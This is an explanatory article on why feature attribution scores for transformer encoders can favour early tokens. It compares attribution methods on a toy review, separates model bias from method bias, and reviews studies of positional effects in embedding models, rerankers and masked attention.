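# Positional bias in attribution scores for transformer models: why early tokens can dominate explanations

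## What are attribution scores, and what does it mean for them to be biased by position?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. For a model that reads text, they give each token (a word or piece of a word) a score for how much it contributed to the output. People usually display these attribution scores as a heat map over the text, which can reveal when a model relies on irrelevant words. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Their explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic.

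Attribution scores have a positional bias when they tend to depend on a token's position as well as its contribution. The usual complaint is that the first tokens of a text get disproportionately high scores. This can happen for different reasons, and not all of them are faults in the explanation. Telling them apart requires a rough idea of how the model turns a text into a prediction.

### From text to verdict

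The models discussed here are mostly encoders. An encoder is a transformer (a neural network built around a mechanism called attention) in which every token can attend to every other. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the classic example, and ModernBERT (2024) is a newer one. Most chat models are decoders, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Developers pretrain an encoder on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a particular task, such as judging whether a review is positive.

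Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write out the path for a simplified one-layer model. Each token first becomes an input embedding, a vector that adds a part for the word and a part for the place:

$$e_t = w_{\text{token}} + p_t$$

The vector $p_t$ is the positional encoding, without which the model would have no information about word order. BERT learns one vector per position during training. It also adds a third vector that marks which segment of the input the token belongs to. *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for the open-source attribution library Captum, shows this in code. ModernBERT instead uses rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position, so it adds no position vector at this stage.

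Attention then mixes the tokens. The model computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each token's vector. A token with query $q$ gives position $t$ the weight

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and it receives the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. A real encoder runs several of these operations ("heads") side by side in each layer, adds the result to what already stood at that position (the residual connection), and applies a small feed-forward network. The output is a hidden embedding, which by now carries information from other tokens as well as its own. The base version of BERT repeats this through twelve layers.

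The encoder produces one vector per token, but a classifier needs a single vector, so a pooling step reduces them to one. BERT-style models put a special token, [CLS], in front of every input, and many classifiers use only its final hidden embedding. Others average the final hidden embeddings of all positions. A linear layer then turns the pooled vector into a score for each class.

### The main attribution methods, on one review

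A toy encoder reads the review "Superb, though slow", ignoring the comma. [CLS] attends to the three words with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their values, on a scale of positive sentiment, are 4, 0 and −2. The words therefore contribute 2, 0 and −0.5, for a total of 1.5, but the output is capped at 1, much as a real classifier's probability flattens out near certainty. Unlike in a real encoder, the attention weights stay fixed when the input changes.

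**Gradient.** The simplest score is the gradient $\nabla_{e_t} f$, which measures how fast the output $f$ would change if the token's input embedding changed slightly. The gradient is a vector with hundreds of entries that must be reduced to one number, and the choice of how to do this can matter a lot. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) averaged five quality tests on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, gradient times input (a close relative of the gradient, described next) averaged 0.796 using the vector's length and 0.364 using the mean of its entries.

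**Gradient times input** is the dot product $e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f$, which has a sign and so can separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. In the toy example, both gradient methods give zero for every word, because the output is at its ceiling and small changes to the input don't affect it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised this objection to gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Without the ceiling, the gradients would equal the attention weights (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25), and gradient times input would be 2, 0 and −0.5.

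**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to add up gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline $x'$, such as an all-zero embedding, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \lambda(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\lambda$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the toy example, the output rises over the first two thirds of the line and is flat for the rest, so each word's score is two thirds of its contribution. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores for the entries of its embedding.

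**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** LRP starts from the output and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed on the way forward:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

LRP keeps the total relevance the same at every layer, as *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) describes for text. In the toy example, an output of 1 splits in the ratio 2 : 0 : −0.5. The original method came from computer vision and does not apply directly to a transformer's attention layers, where *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that conservation of relevance can fail badly. That paper's solution treats part of the forward computation as a constant, as the toy example does with its attention weights. LRP also needs a rule for the relevance that reaches the positional encoding.

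**LIME**, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes random sets of words, records the output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The coefficients are the scores. If all eight versions of the toy review (every combination of words kept and deleted) count equally, "superb" gets 1.25 and "slow" gets −0.25. If only the full review and the versions missing one word count, the scores become 1.5 and 0. In the standard text version that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so a word that both opens and closes a review gets a single score for both positions.

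**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value from game theory. Add the tokens one at a time, note how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives, and average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of tokens and $S$ runs over the subsets without $i$. "Superb" raises the output by 1 if we add it before "slow" and by 1.5 if we add it after, so its score is the average, 1.25. The number of subsets doubles with every token, so in practice people estimate the score from a sample of them.

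**Attention rollout**, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), uses only the attention weights. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes in the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, $\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I$, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The [CLS] row of the product gives the scores. In the one-layer toy example, [CLS] gets a score of 0.5 and the words share the rest.

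| Method | superb | though | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| LRP | 1.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| LIME (equal weights) | 1.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| SHAP | 1.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Unlike the other scores, rollout gives "though", which has no effect, the same score as "slow", which counts against the verdict, because it ignores the values and everything the model does with them later. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also doesn't depend on which class one wants to explain. Its agreement with other measures of token importance varies. In a six-layer model that Abnar and Zuidema trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, final-layer rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking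 out each token, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. In a small BERT variant fine-tuned on movie-review sentiment, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13.

Attribution methods disagree in the same way on real models. Lopardo and colleagues ran several of these methods on one sentiment prediction. All of them rated "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative, and the attention-based scores ranked "popular" above it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a token to be absent. So a disagreement between two methods about the first token of a text does not by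 itself mean that either is wrong.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attribution score is wrong if it is unfaithful to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. The paper describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the more plausible explanations accompany the correct answers, but none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its prediction.

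Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the scores with words that human annotators have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. To test faithfulness, researchers commonly delete or mask the top-scoring tokens and see whether the model's performance drops. Atanasova and colleagues ran both kinds of test and found that a high result on one did not guarantee a high result on the other. Masking is still a proxy, since nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems right for positional bias too, since a method can be faithful enough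 in the middle of a text and poor at its edges.

### Three reasons for a high score on an early token

Early tokens may score highly simply because the relevant content comes early. The newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers at the top of a post, so a heat map of its decisions would highlight the top. But the classifier only counted words, with no information about their order, and could not have favoured early ones. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) point out more generally in *Explanation Bias is a Product* that class signals do not fall evenly across positions in natural text, so we should not expect scores to be even either.

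Another possibility is model bias, where the model's output depends on some positions more than the task warrants. If an encoder gives the first few tokens extra weight, whatever they are, a faithful method will assign them high scores. Those scores may look odd to a reader who can see that the important sentence comes last, but they accurately reflect the model's behavior, so hiding them would make the explanation worse.

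Method bias is the only kind in which the score itself is wrong, because the attribution method favours some positions more than the model actually depends on them. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias in their own method, rollout. In a decoder, later tokens are hidden from earlier ones, so attention accumulates on the start of the text, and rollout will be biased toward those tokens unless one corrects for how many positions each token can attend to. Kamp and colleagues argue more generally that if the model were the only source of bias, every method applied to the same trained model would show the same bias, but different methods show different biases.

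Moving the decisive word makes the difference concrete. Rewrite the review as "Though slow, superb", so that "superb" goes from first place to last, and compare three versions of the toy, using integrated gradients as the faithful method:

- **Content only.** The attention weights belong to the words: "superb" gets 0.5 wherever it stands.
- **Model bias.** The weights belong to the places: whatever stands first gets 0.5, and the other two words get 0.25 each.
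- **Method bias.** The model is the content-only one, but the attribution method adds 0.5 to the score of whatever stands first.

| | Model's output | Drop in output if "superb" is deleted | Score of "superb" | Score of "though" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 1.33 → 1.33 | 0 → 0 |
| Model bias | 1 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.33 → 1.00 | 0 → 0 |
| Method bias | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 1.83 → 1.33 | 0 → 0.5 |

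If the scores depend on content alone, "superb" keeps its high score when it moves. Under both kinds of bias its score falls after the move, so telling the two apart also requires looking at the model's behaviour. Under model bias, the output falls too, and deleting "superb" lowers it less than before. Under method bias, the model behaves as it did before the move, but "though" gets a score of 0.5 although deleting it would not change the output.

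Real cases are harder to judge because word order carries meaning. A person might well find "Though slow, superb" the warmer of the two reviews, so a model whose output shifts a little is not necessarily biased. Deciding whether the shift is "more than the task warrants" requires a judgement about the task. It can also be hard to separate content from model bias. If nearly all the training reviews open with their verdict, a model that learns to give openings more weight has learned a real pattern, and it goes wrong only on reviews written differently.

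Method bias can also be hard to detect. When a text opens with its verdict, a method that inflates the scores of early tokens will tend to highlight the words a human would have picked. Its explanations will look plausible and match human annotations well, but for a reason unrelated to the model. Deletion tests are safer but not decisive, since a text with its first words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues described this general problem in 2017, reporting that no empirical test they could think of could separate the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

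## Do fine-tuned encoders concentrate information in early tokens?

Before blaming an attribution method for high scores on early tokens, it helps to know how far encoders really favour the start of a text. The claim that they "concentrate information in early tokens" can mean two things:

- (a) The pooled output depends more on text near the start than on text further along.
- (b) The final hidden embeddings at early positions hold more of the information that the task needs.

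Several experiments support (a), with exceptions. Very few test (b), and most of those point against it.

### How the two claims come apart

Suppose an encoder averages its final hidden embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_n$ into a pooled vector $s$. A small change to the input embedding $e_i$ then reaches $s$ through every position:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_i}$$

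Claim (a) is that this total tends to be larger for small $i$. Claim (b) is that an individual $h_t$ contains more information about the right answer for small $t$. Either claim can hold without the other. If attention copied the first sentence into every position, the output would depend heavily on that sentence, but the last hidden embedding would be as informative as the first. If attention instead gathered the whole text evenly into the first word's position, that position would hold the most information, but the output would depend no more on the opening than on the ending.

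*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured how much each input token contributes to the hidden embedding at its own position, and found that attention mixes tokens strongly from layer three on. A token's identity could often still be recovered even where other tokens had contributed more. But by the last layer of a twelve-layer encoder, much of the information in the embedding at position 5 may have come from other tokens.

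In classifiers that read only [CLS], claim (b) is true of the [CLS] position by design, since training pushes everything the classifier needs into it. The open question is whether the claim also holds for the positions of ordinary words.

### Adding and removing text

Embedding models are the easiest place to test (a). Most are pretrained transformers that developers fine-tune to turn a whole text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One can test how much a piece of text matters by changing it and measuring how far the vector for the whole text turns.

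In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless filler (an extended "Lorem ipsum") at the beginning, middle or end of 200 texts from each of five collections, including medical papers, Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. The filler ranged from 5% to 100% of each text's length. They report testing eight models but name only seven. Filler at the start lowered the similarity to the original embedding by up to 8.5% more than filler in the middle, and up to 12.3% more than filler at the end.

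Removing real sentences gave a similar result. When the researchers cut half the sentences from the beginning, the median similarity was 10.6% lower than when they cut half from the end. Cutting from the middle left a median similarity of 95%, no worse than cutting from the end. So the opening had more influence than the middle or end, but influence did not decline steadily after the opening.

In these tests, text added at the start also shifts everything after it, while text added at the end shifts nothing, so some of the effect could come from the displacement. Displacement probably doesn't explain all of it, because models with rotary encoding showed the largest gap, and rotary encoding depends only on the distances between tokens, which stay the same when a whole passage shifts together. Another weakness is that Lee and colleagues cut the end off texts that exceed a model's length limit.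 If a text already fills the window, filler added at the end is cut off and changes nothing, while filler added at the start pushes real text out.

Their second approach was a regression. They embedded each sentence separately and looked for the weights that best rebuild the document's embedding $d$ from the sentence embeddings $v_i$:

$$d \approx \sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

On average the fit explained 87.6% of the variance in the document embeddings, so the weights $\beta_i$ are a reasonable first estimate of each sentence's importance. The weights were lower for sentences further from the start of the document. Because people tend to put important things first, Lee and colleagues also shuffled the sentences before embedding the documents. The sentence that ended up first still tended to get a higher weight.

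| Positional encoding | Similarity, filler at start | Similarity, filler at end | Correlation of weight with position, shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors, as in BERT | 0.885 | 0.963 | −0.128 |
| Rotary (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 | −0.116 |
| ALiBi (a penalty on attention that grows with distance) | 0.981 | 0.999 | −0.076 |

The similarities in the table are for filler amounting to 20% of the content. The correlations are highly statistically significant but small. Squaring them shows that position accounts for less than 2% of the variation in sentence weights. The shuffled regression is good evidence both that the bias exists and that it is modest in the average text.

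### Why a similar segment need not be an important one

Another popular test compares the embedding of the full text with the embeddings of its parts. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), a study of document search, cut 10,000 Wikipedia passages into a beginning, a middle and an end. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the full text had a similarity of 0.8695 with the beginning, 0.7451 with the middle and 0.7251 with the end. For all six models tested, the full text was most similar to the beginning, both on these passages and on 10,000 educational web pages. The order of the middle and the end was less consistent. On the web pages, the full text was more similar to the end than to the middle for text-embedding-3-large and two other models.

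These numbers don't necessarily measure the share of attention each part receives, because a model with no positional bias can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model ignores order and simply adds up the vectors of three segments. The opening introduces two topics, so its vector is $(0.71, 0.71)$. The middle covers the first topic, $(1, 0)$, and the end covers the second, $(0, 1)$. The total points in the direction $(1, 1)$, so its similarity is 1.00 with the opening and 0.71 with each of the others. Yet deleting the opening, the segment most similar to the whole, doesn't change the embedding's direction, because the other two segments also add up to $(1, 1)$. Deleting either of the others lowers the similarity to the original embedding to 0.92.

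Position may also skew this comparison, because a segment embedded on its own always starts at position one. The beginning keeps the positions it had in the full text, while the middle and end shift to earlier ones. That alone could make the beginning's embedding look more like that of the full text. The regression by Lee and colleagues has the same problem, since they also embedded each sentence on its own.

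A better test is whether the models perform worse when a task depends on late content. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* took 92,749 questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, and grouped them by where in the passage the answer begins. Each model searched for the right passage for each question, and the study scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards putting the right passage near the top of the first ten results. For text-embedding-3-large, the score fell from 85.2 when the answer began in the first 100 characters to 71.1 when it began after character 500. BM25, a classic keyword method that ignores word order, rose from 76.6 to 79.5 on the same groups, which suggests that the drop wasn't simply due to harder questions about late content.

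The study repeated this on longer web passages, with questions that a language model had written about a known part of each passage. Setting those results beside the similarities for the same kind of text shows how loosely the two go together:

| Model | Similarity to whole: beginning minus end | Retrieval score: change from beginning to end |
|---|---|---|
| bge-m3 (single vector) | 0.137 | −8.3 |
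| text-embedding-3-large | 0.117 | −4.0 |
| stella_en_400M_v5 | 0.098 | −9.2 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.086 | −5.7 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.078 | +0.8 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.057 | −4.7 |

NV-Embed-v2 has a larger similarity gap than voyage-3-large, yet it retrieved late content as well as early content, while voyage-3-large lost almost five points. NV-Embed-v2 and gte-Qwen2 both started out as large language models and are not BERT-style encoders. The retrieval test uses different questions for early and late content instead of moving the same content, but BM25's scores stayed stable, so differences between the questions are unlikely to explain the drop.

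### Moving the same text around

The cleanest way to separate the effects of content and position is to move the same content to different positions. In *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, Wu and Albreiki (2025) did this with relatives of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space so that a caption can retrieve its picture. They split each caption into six segments, replaced all but one with padding tokens, and moved the remaining segment through all six positions while keeping the picture the same.

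Every segment worked best when placed first, regardless of its original position. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on long captions, returned the right picture as the top result 58.1% of the time when the original opening segment was placed first and 27.8% when it was placed last. Comparing different segments in the same position showed that opening segments were also the most informative. Early text therefore mattered because of both its content and its position, and counting how often it mattered would not have separated the two effects.

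When Wu and Albreiki trained a copy of Long-CLIP on captions with shuffled sentences, the drop shrank from 30.3 to 19.9 percentage points. In TULIP, a related model that uses rotary encoding, accuracy fell from 66% to 6.5% when the opening segment moved two places. Most image encoders instead favoured both the first and last regions of the picture, although the centre carried the most information.

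These results may not fully apply to ordinary encoders, for two reasons. First, a segment placed last follows a long run of padding, which is unusual input for a model that normally sees padding only after the text. Replacing the padding with Lorem ipsum gave a similar trend, which eases this concern. Second, CLIP's text encoder uses causal attention, like a decoder, so its results are less certain to transfer to BERT and its descendants.

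Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied Laya, a public model built on ModernBERT that answers multiple-choice questions about a text in a single pass. They took 177 short labelled texts, such as a customer comment with a known sentiment, and placed each one inside 1,800 tokens of office boilerplate about room bookings and badge rules. The full input fit in the model's context window.

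Laya answered 60.5% of questions correctly when the decisive text came first, but only 38.4% when 100 tokens of boilerplate preceded it. Guessing would give 27.0%. A version fine-tuned on short texts fell further, from 81.9% to 34.5%. A version also trained on long documents fell only from 84.2% to 74.0%, so the effect is not a fixed property of the architecture.

This looks like a strong case for (a), but the details don't fit a simple preference for early text:

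- In documents of about 600 tokens, the released model scored 57.6% with the decisive text at the start, 35.0% in the middle and 41.8% at the end.
- In documents of 400 tokens, it scored 29% with the decisive text 100 tokens in and 50% with it at the very end.
- When two texts with opposite sentiments stood next to each other, the answer followed the later one in 68% of cases. With 100 to 400 tokens between them, neither had a clear advantage.

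Being first helped most, followed by being last, but being early without being first did not help. Part of the reason may be Laya's layout. The question and answer options come before the text, and the model reads its answer from slots beside the options, so the start of the text is right next to those slots. Khan and T did not test this. They suggest that the model judges the document as a whole, so it treats a document that is mostly boilerplate as unremarkable. The documents are also artificial, and with so few items the margins of error are around seven points.

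Laya also depends on position in a cruder way, because it truncates its input. By default it reads 512 tokens, including the question, and drops the rest without warning. When the text needed to answer the question came after the cutoff, accuracy was 26.4%, about the same as guessing. A token past the limit can't affect the output, so its only faithful attribution score is zero, even if it looks relevant to a reader.

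### A reranker whose explanations pointed to the start

These studies all measured the model's behaviour directly. In an early case from 2021, the first hint came from attribution scores. *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, by Jiang, Tang and colleagues, examined a BERT model fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft dataset of search queries and passages. The model reads a query and a passage together and judges whether the passage is relevant.

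Their attribution method adds noise to the hidden embeddings $X$ after a chosen layer:

$$T = \mu \odot X + (1-\mu) \odot \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\mu$ sets how much of each entry of each embedding is kept, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The method adjusts $\mu$ to keep as little information as possible while preserving the prediction. A position scores highly if its information must be kept to preserve the prediction. In a deletion test, removing the method's top-ranked tokens lowered the predicted probability the most, by 0.565, compared with 0.265 for integrated gradients, 0.135 for random tokens and 0.043 for LIME.

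Jiang and colleagues took the twenty highest-scoring tokens for each of 1,000 relevant query–passage pairs and counted how often they fell at each position in the passage, summing over all 24 layers. The high-scoring tokens were concentrated in roughly the first twenty positions. Raw counts exaggerate this a little because short passages have no late positions. Relevant passages may well also open with the answer, which would put high-scoring tokens early even without a positional bias in the model.

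So the researchers swapped the first two sentences, shuffled them all or reversed their order. Later tokens then mattered somewhat more, but those at the start still dominated. The scores mostly stayed with the positions rather than moving with the words, as they would have in the previous section's toy example if content had driven them.

That leaves open whether the bias was in the model or in the method, so the effect on the rankings matters. The share of queries for which the model ranked a relevant passage first fell from 27.6% to 21.9% after the swap, to 20.0% after shuffling and to 18.1% after reversal, so the model itself was clearly sensitive to order. But shuffled sentences also make less sense, since a "he" or "this" may now come before whatever it refers to, and a good reranker might reasonably rank such a passage lower. When the model wrongly ranked an irrelevant passage above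 the relevant one, words from the query tended to appear earlier in the irrelevant passage. Jiang and colleagues describe this only as a correlation.

Some evidence suggests the bias was specific to this model. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* tested three newer rerankers, which also read the question and passage together, and found almost no positional effect. One of them, bge-reranker-v2-m3, scored 95.2 when the answer was at the beginning or middle of a long passage and 94.7 when it was at the end. Reading the question and passage together evidently allows a model to find late content, even if one trained on MS MARCO in 2021 had learned a bias toward early content.

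### What do the final hidden embeddings hold?

To test claim (b), one could train a small classifier, or probe, on the final hidden embedding at each position and compare the probes' accuracy. One could also use activation patching, which means running the model on two texts with different labels, copying the hidden embedding at one position from the first run into the second, and checking whether the prediction changes. Both experiments would need shuffled or relocated content, for the same reasons as before. Very few results of this kind have been published for fine-tuned encoders.

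The most direct test comes from *PoWER-BERT* (Goyal, Choudhury et al., 2020), a paper on making BERT faster. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of movie-review sentences, then made it predict from other positions instead of [CLS]. Accuracy was 92.43% with [CLS] and fell by an average of 1.2% at the other positions, with a standard deviation across positions of 0.23%. If early positions held much more of the relevant information, accuracy should have varied far more between positions. Goyal and colleagues attribute the result to "diffusion of information", in which the hidden embeddings grow more alike from layer to layer, until almost any of them is enough to make the prediction.

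This counts against (b), at least for short texts. An encoder can easily spread a single sentence's information across all its positions, and a two-way sentiment label needs little space. We don't know whether the same would hold for a twelve-way topic decision on a 2,000-token document.

First words do have unusual hidden embeddings, but these seem to carry less information than those of other words. In *Lost in Context?*, Wang and Zhang (2022) studied pretrained models without fine-tuning. They measured how similar a word's embeddings were across sentences where it had the same sense and position, then subtracted the similarity of randomly chosen words. The result was 0.422 for the first word of a sentence and about 0.2 everywhere else. Putting "She said:" in front of the sentence lowered the first-word result to 0.311, although the word and its meaning were the same.

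High similarity between embeddings could reflect a stable representation of meaning, but it could equally mean that the embeddings contain little information about context. Wang and Zhang tested this by using BERT's embeddings to predict whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The predictions were correct 53.5% of the time for pairs of first words, barely better than chance, compared with 67.9% for other pairs. The test used one similarity threshold for all positions, so some of the errors may only mean that first words needed a higher one. Even so, it would be backwards to conclude that first-word embeddings are unusually informative because they are unusually consistent.

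Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, give a hint in the same direction for fine-tuned models. They broke each token's final embedding into a few features from a learned dictionary, many of which correspond to grammatical roles, and studied what survives when the model averages the tokens. They mention among the limitations that, in preliminary plots, early tokens activate fewer high-information features than later ones. They suspect that later tokens have absorbed more context, but that explanation fits decoders better than the three encoders they studied, in which the first token can attend to as much of the sentence as the last. They give no figures for the pattern, and a feature that is informative about grammar isn't necessarily informative about a task, so their observation is more a reason to run the experiment than a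 result.

The best evidence in favour of (b) comes from search models that skip pooling. ColBERT and its relatives keep a separate final embedding $d$ for every token of a document $D$, match each token $q$ of the query $Q$ to its closest counterpart, and add up the matches:

$$\text{score}(Q, D) = \sum_{q \in Q} \max_{d \in D}\; q \cdot d$$

If such a model struggles with late content, pooling cannot be the reason, and the late embeddings themselves must be less useful. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* found that they do struggle. The score of colbertv2.0 on the SQuAD passages fell from 91.9 for the earliest answers to 84.6 for the latest. (It fell much further on the long web passages, but those average 707 words, and the BERT model underneath can't read more than 512 tokens.)

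The study also allows a rough comparison of the two claims within one model, because bge-m3 can produce either a single vector for a text or one vector per token. On SQuAD, the single-vector version scored 9.9 points lower for the latest answers than for the earliest, and the per-token version scored 3.5 points lower. On the long web passages, the drops were 8.3 and 5.4 points. The late embeddings seem somewhat worse, but a good part of the loss appears only when the model must compress the text into one vector. The study ran the per-token version on a smaller sample of the questions, so this split is approximate.

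Engineers who want to shrink ColBERT's large indexes sometimes keep only the first few token embeddings of each document, as Kankanampati, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A Voronoi Cell Formulation for Principled Token Pruning in Late-Interaction Retrieval Models*, note. It is a sensible trick for documents that open with their main point, so its use says little about positions as such. Their own method is closer to a test of (b). It scores each embedding $d_i$ by how much the best match would drop, on average over possible query vectors, if that embedding were missing:

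$$\text{Error}(d_i) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[m(q, D) - m(q, D \setminus \{d_i\})\big]$$

Here $m(q, D)$ is the similarity between $q$ and its closest match in $D$. Averaging this error by position over shuffled documents would produce a position profile for the final hidden embeddings. But Kankanampati and colleagues treat every query direction as equally likely, so an unusual embedding can score highly even if it is useless for real queries. A proper test would use queries that people actually ask.

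## Why would an encoder give early text more weight?

Nothing in the basic design of an encoder obviously favours the start of a text. Every token can attend to every other, and averaging the final hidden embeddings gives each position equal weight. Researchers have looked for the cause in the positional encoding, the pooling token's attention and the training data. The best-developed theory of early bias concerns the causal mask, which encoders don't have.

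### Causal masking

In a decoder, the causal mask hides later tokens from earlier ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that stacking layers of masked attention concentrates their combined attention on the first token.

Take three tokens, each spreading its attention evenly over everything it can see. The first sees only itself, the second gives half its attention to the first, and the third gives a third to each. After one layer, the third position holds an even mix of all three tokens. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but the second position is now half first token, and the third position is one third first token. The first token's share of the third position becomes

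$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{11}{18}\approx 0.61$$

It reaches 0.79 after three layers and passes 0.999 after eleven. Wu and colleagues show that, as long as the model's weights stay bounded, the same happens for any text and any attention pattern, because softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. They also use this result to explain attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention whatever their content.

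The proof leaves out residual connections, which carry each position's own vector forward. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add them back by giving attention a weight $\lambda$ in each layer and the position's own vector the remaining $1-\lambda$. In the three-token example, the third position then contains these shares of the first, second and third tokens:

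| Layers | Attention only | With residual connection, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |

With the residual connection, the middle token has the smallest share after two or three layers, so the profile is U-shaped. At a constant $\lambda$, the first token still dominates eventually as layers are added. Later tokens keep a share at unlimited depth only if the $\lambda$ values have a finite sum across layers. When Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for each layer of real decoders, the average distance between their predicted profiles and the measured influence of each position was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for attention alone.

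None of this explains why an encoder would favour early text. Without the mask, every position in the example remains an even mix of the three tokens at any depth. Wu and colleagues also prove that when the first $K$ tokens can all attend to one another, attention converges on those $K$ tokens as a group, and each keeps a share. An encoder is in effect the case where the group is the whole text. Real attention is uneven, so some positions may still gain more than others, but the pattern of connections doesn't determine which.

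Wu and colleagues also trained small two-layer networks to find the item in a list that matched a query, using data in which the match always came first or last. With positional encoding, the networks learned to favour both ends, whether or not they had a mask. With a mask and no positional encoding, they learned to favour only the beginning. So a network without a mask can learn a positional preference from skewed data if it receives some information about position.

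Even in decoders, the causal mask doesn't determine which end of the input a trained model favors. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) asked two decoders questions in five languages, with the one relevant passage at the top, middle or bottom of a list. Averaged over three versions of the prompt, Llama3-8B did best with the passage at the top in all five languages, while Qwen2.5-7B did best with it at the bottom in four.

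Two of those versions attached relevance scores to the passages, and in one of them the scores were misleading. In the plain version, Qwen did best with late passages in only three languages (English, German and Hindi), and the late position beat the top by at most 2.4 percentage points. Llama did better with passages at the top than at the bottom, by 2.1 to 8.5 points. Qwen looks closer to neutral than to strongly late-biased, but masking alone still wouldn't predict that.

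### Do all positions turn into copies of the first?

Menschikov and colleagues also suggest that a pull towards the first token could make all the hidden embeddings in a text grow alike, an effect called token homogenization. They split attention into a part that follows content and a part that always goes to the first token:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{content}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{first}}$$

If $w$ is below one half in every layer, each position takes in more of the first token with each layer until all positions resemble it. The early preference is a premise of this argument, so the argument doesn't explain it. Menschikov and colleagues also expect residual connections to prevent a full collapse.

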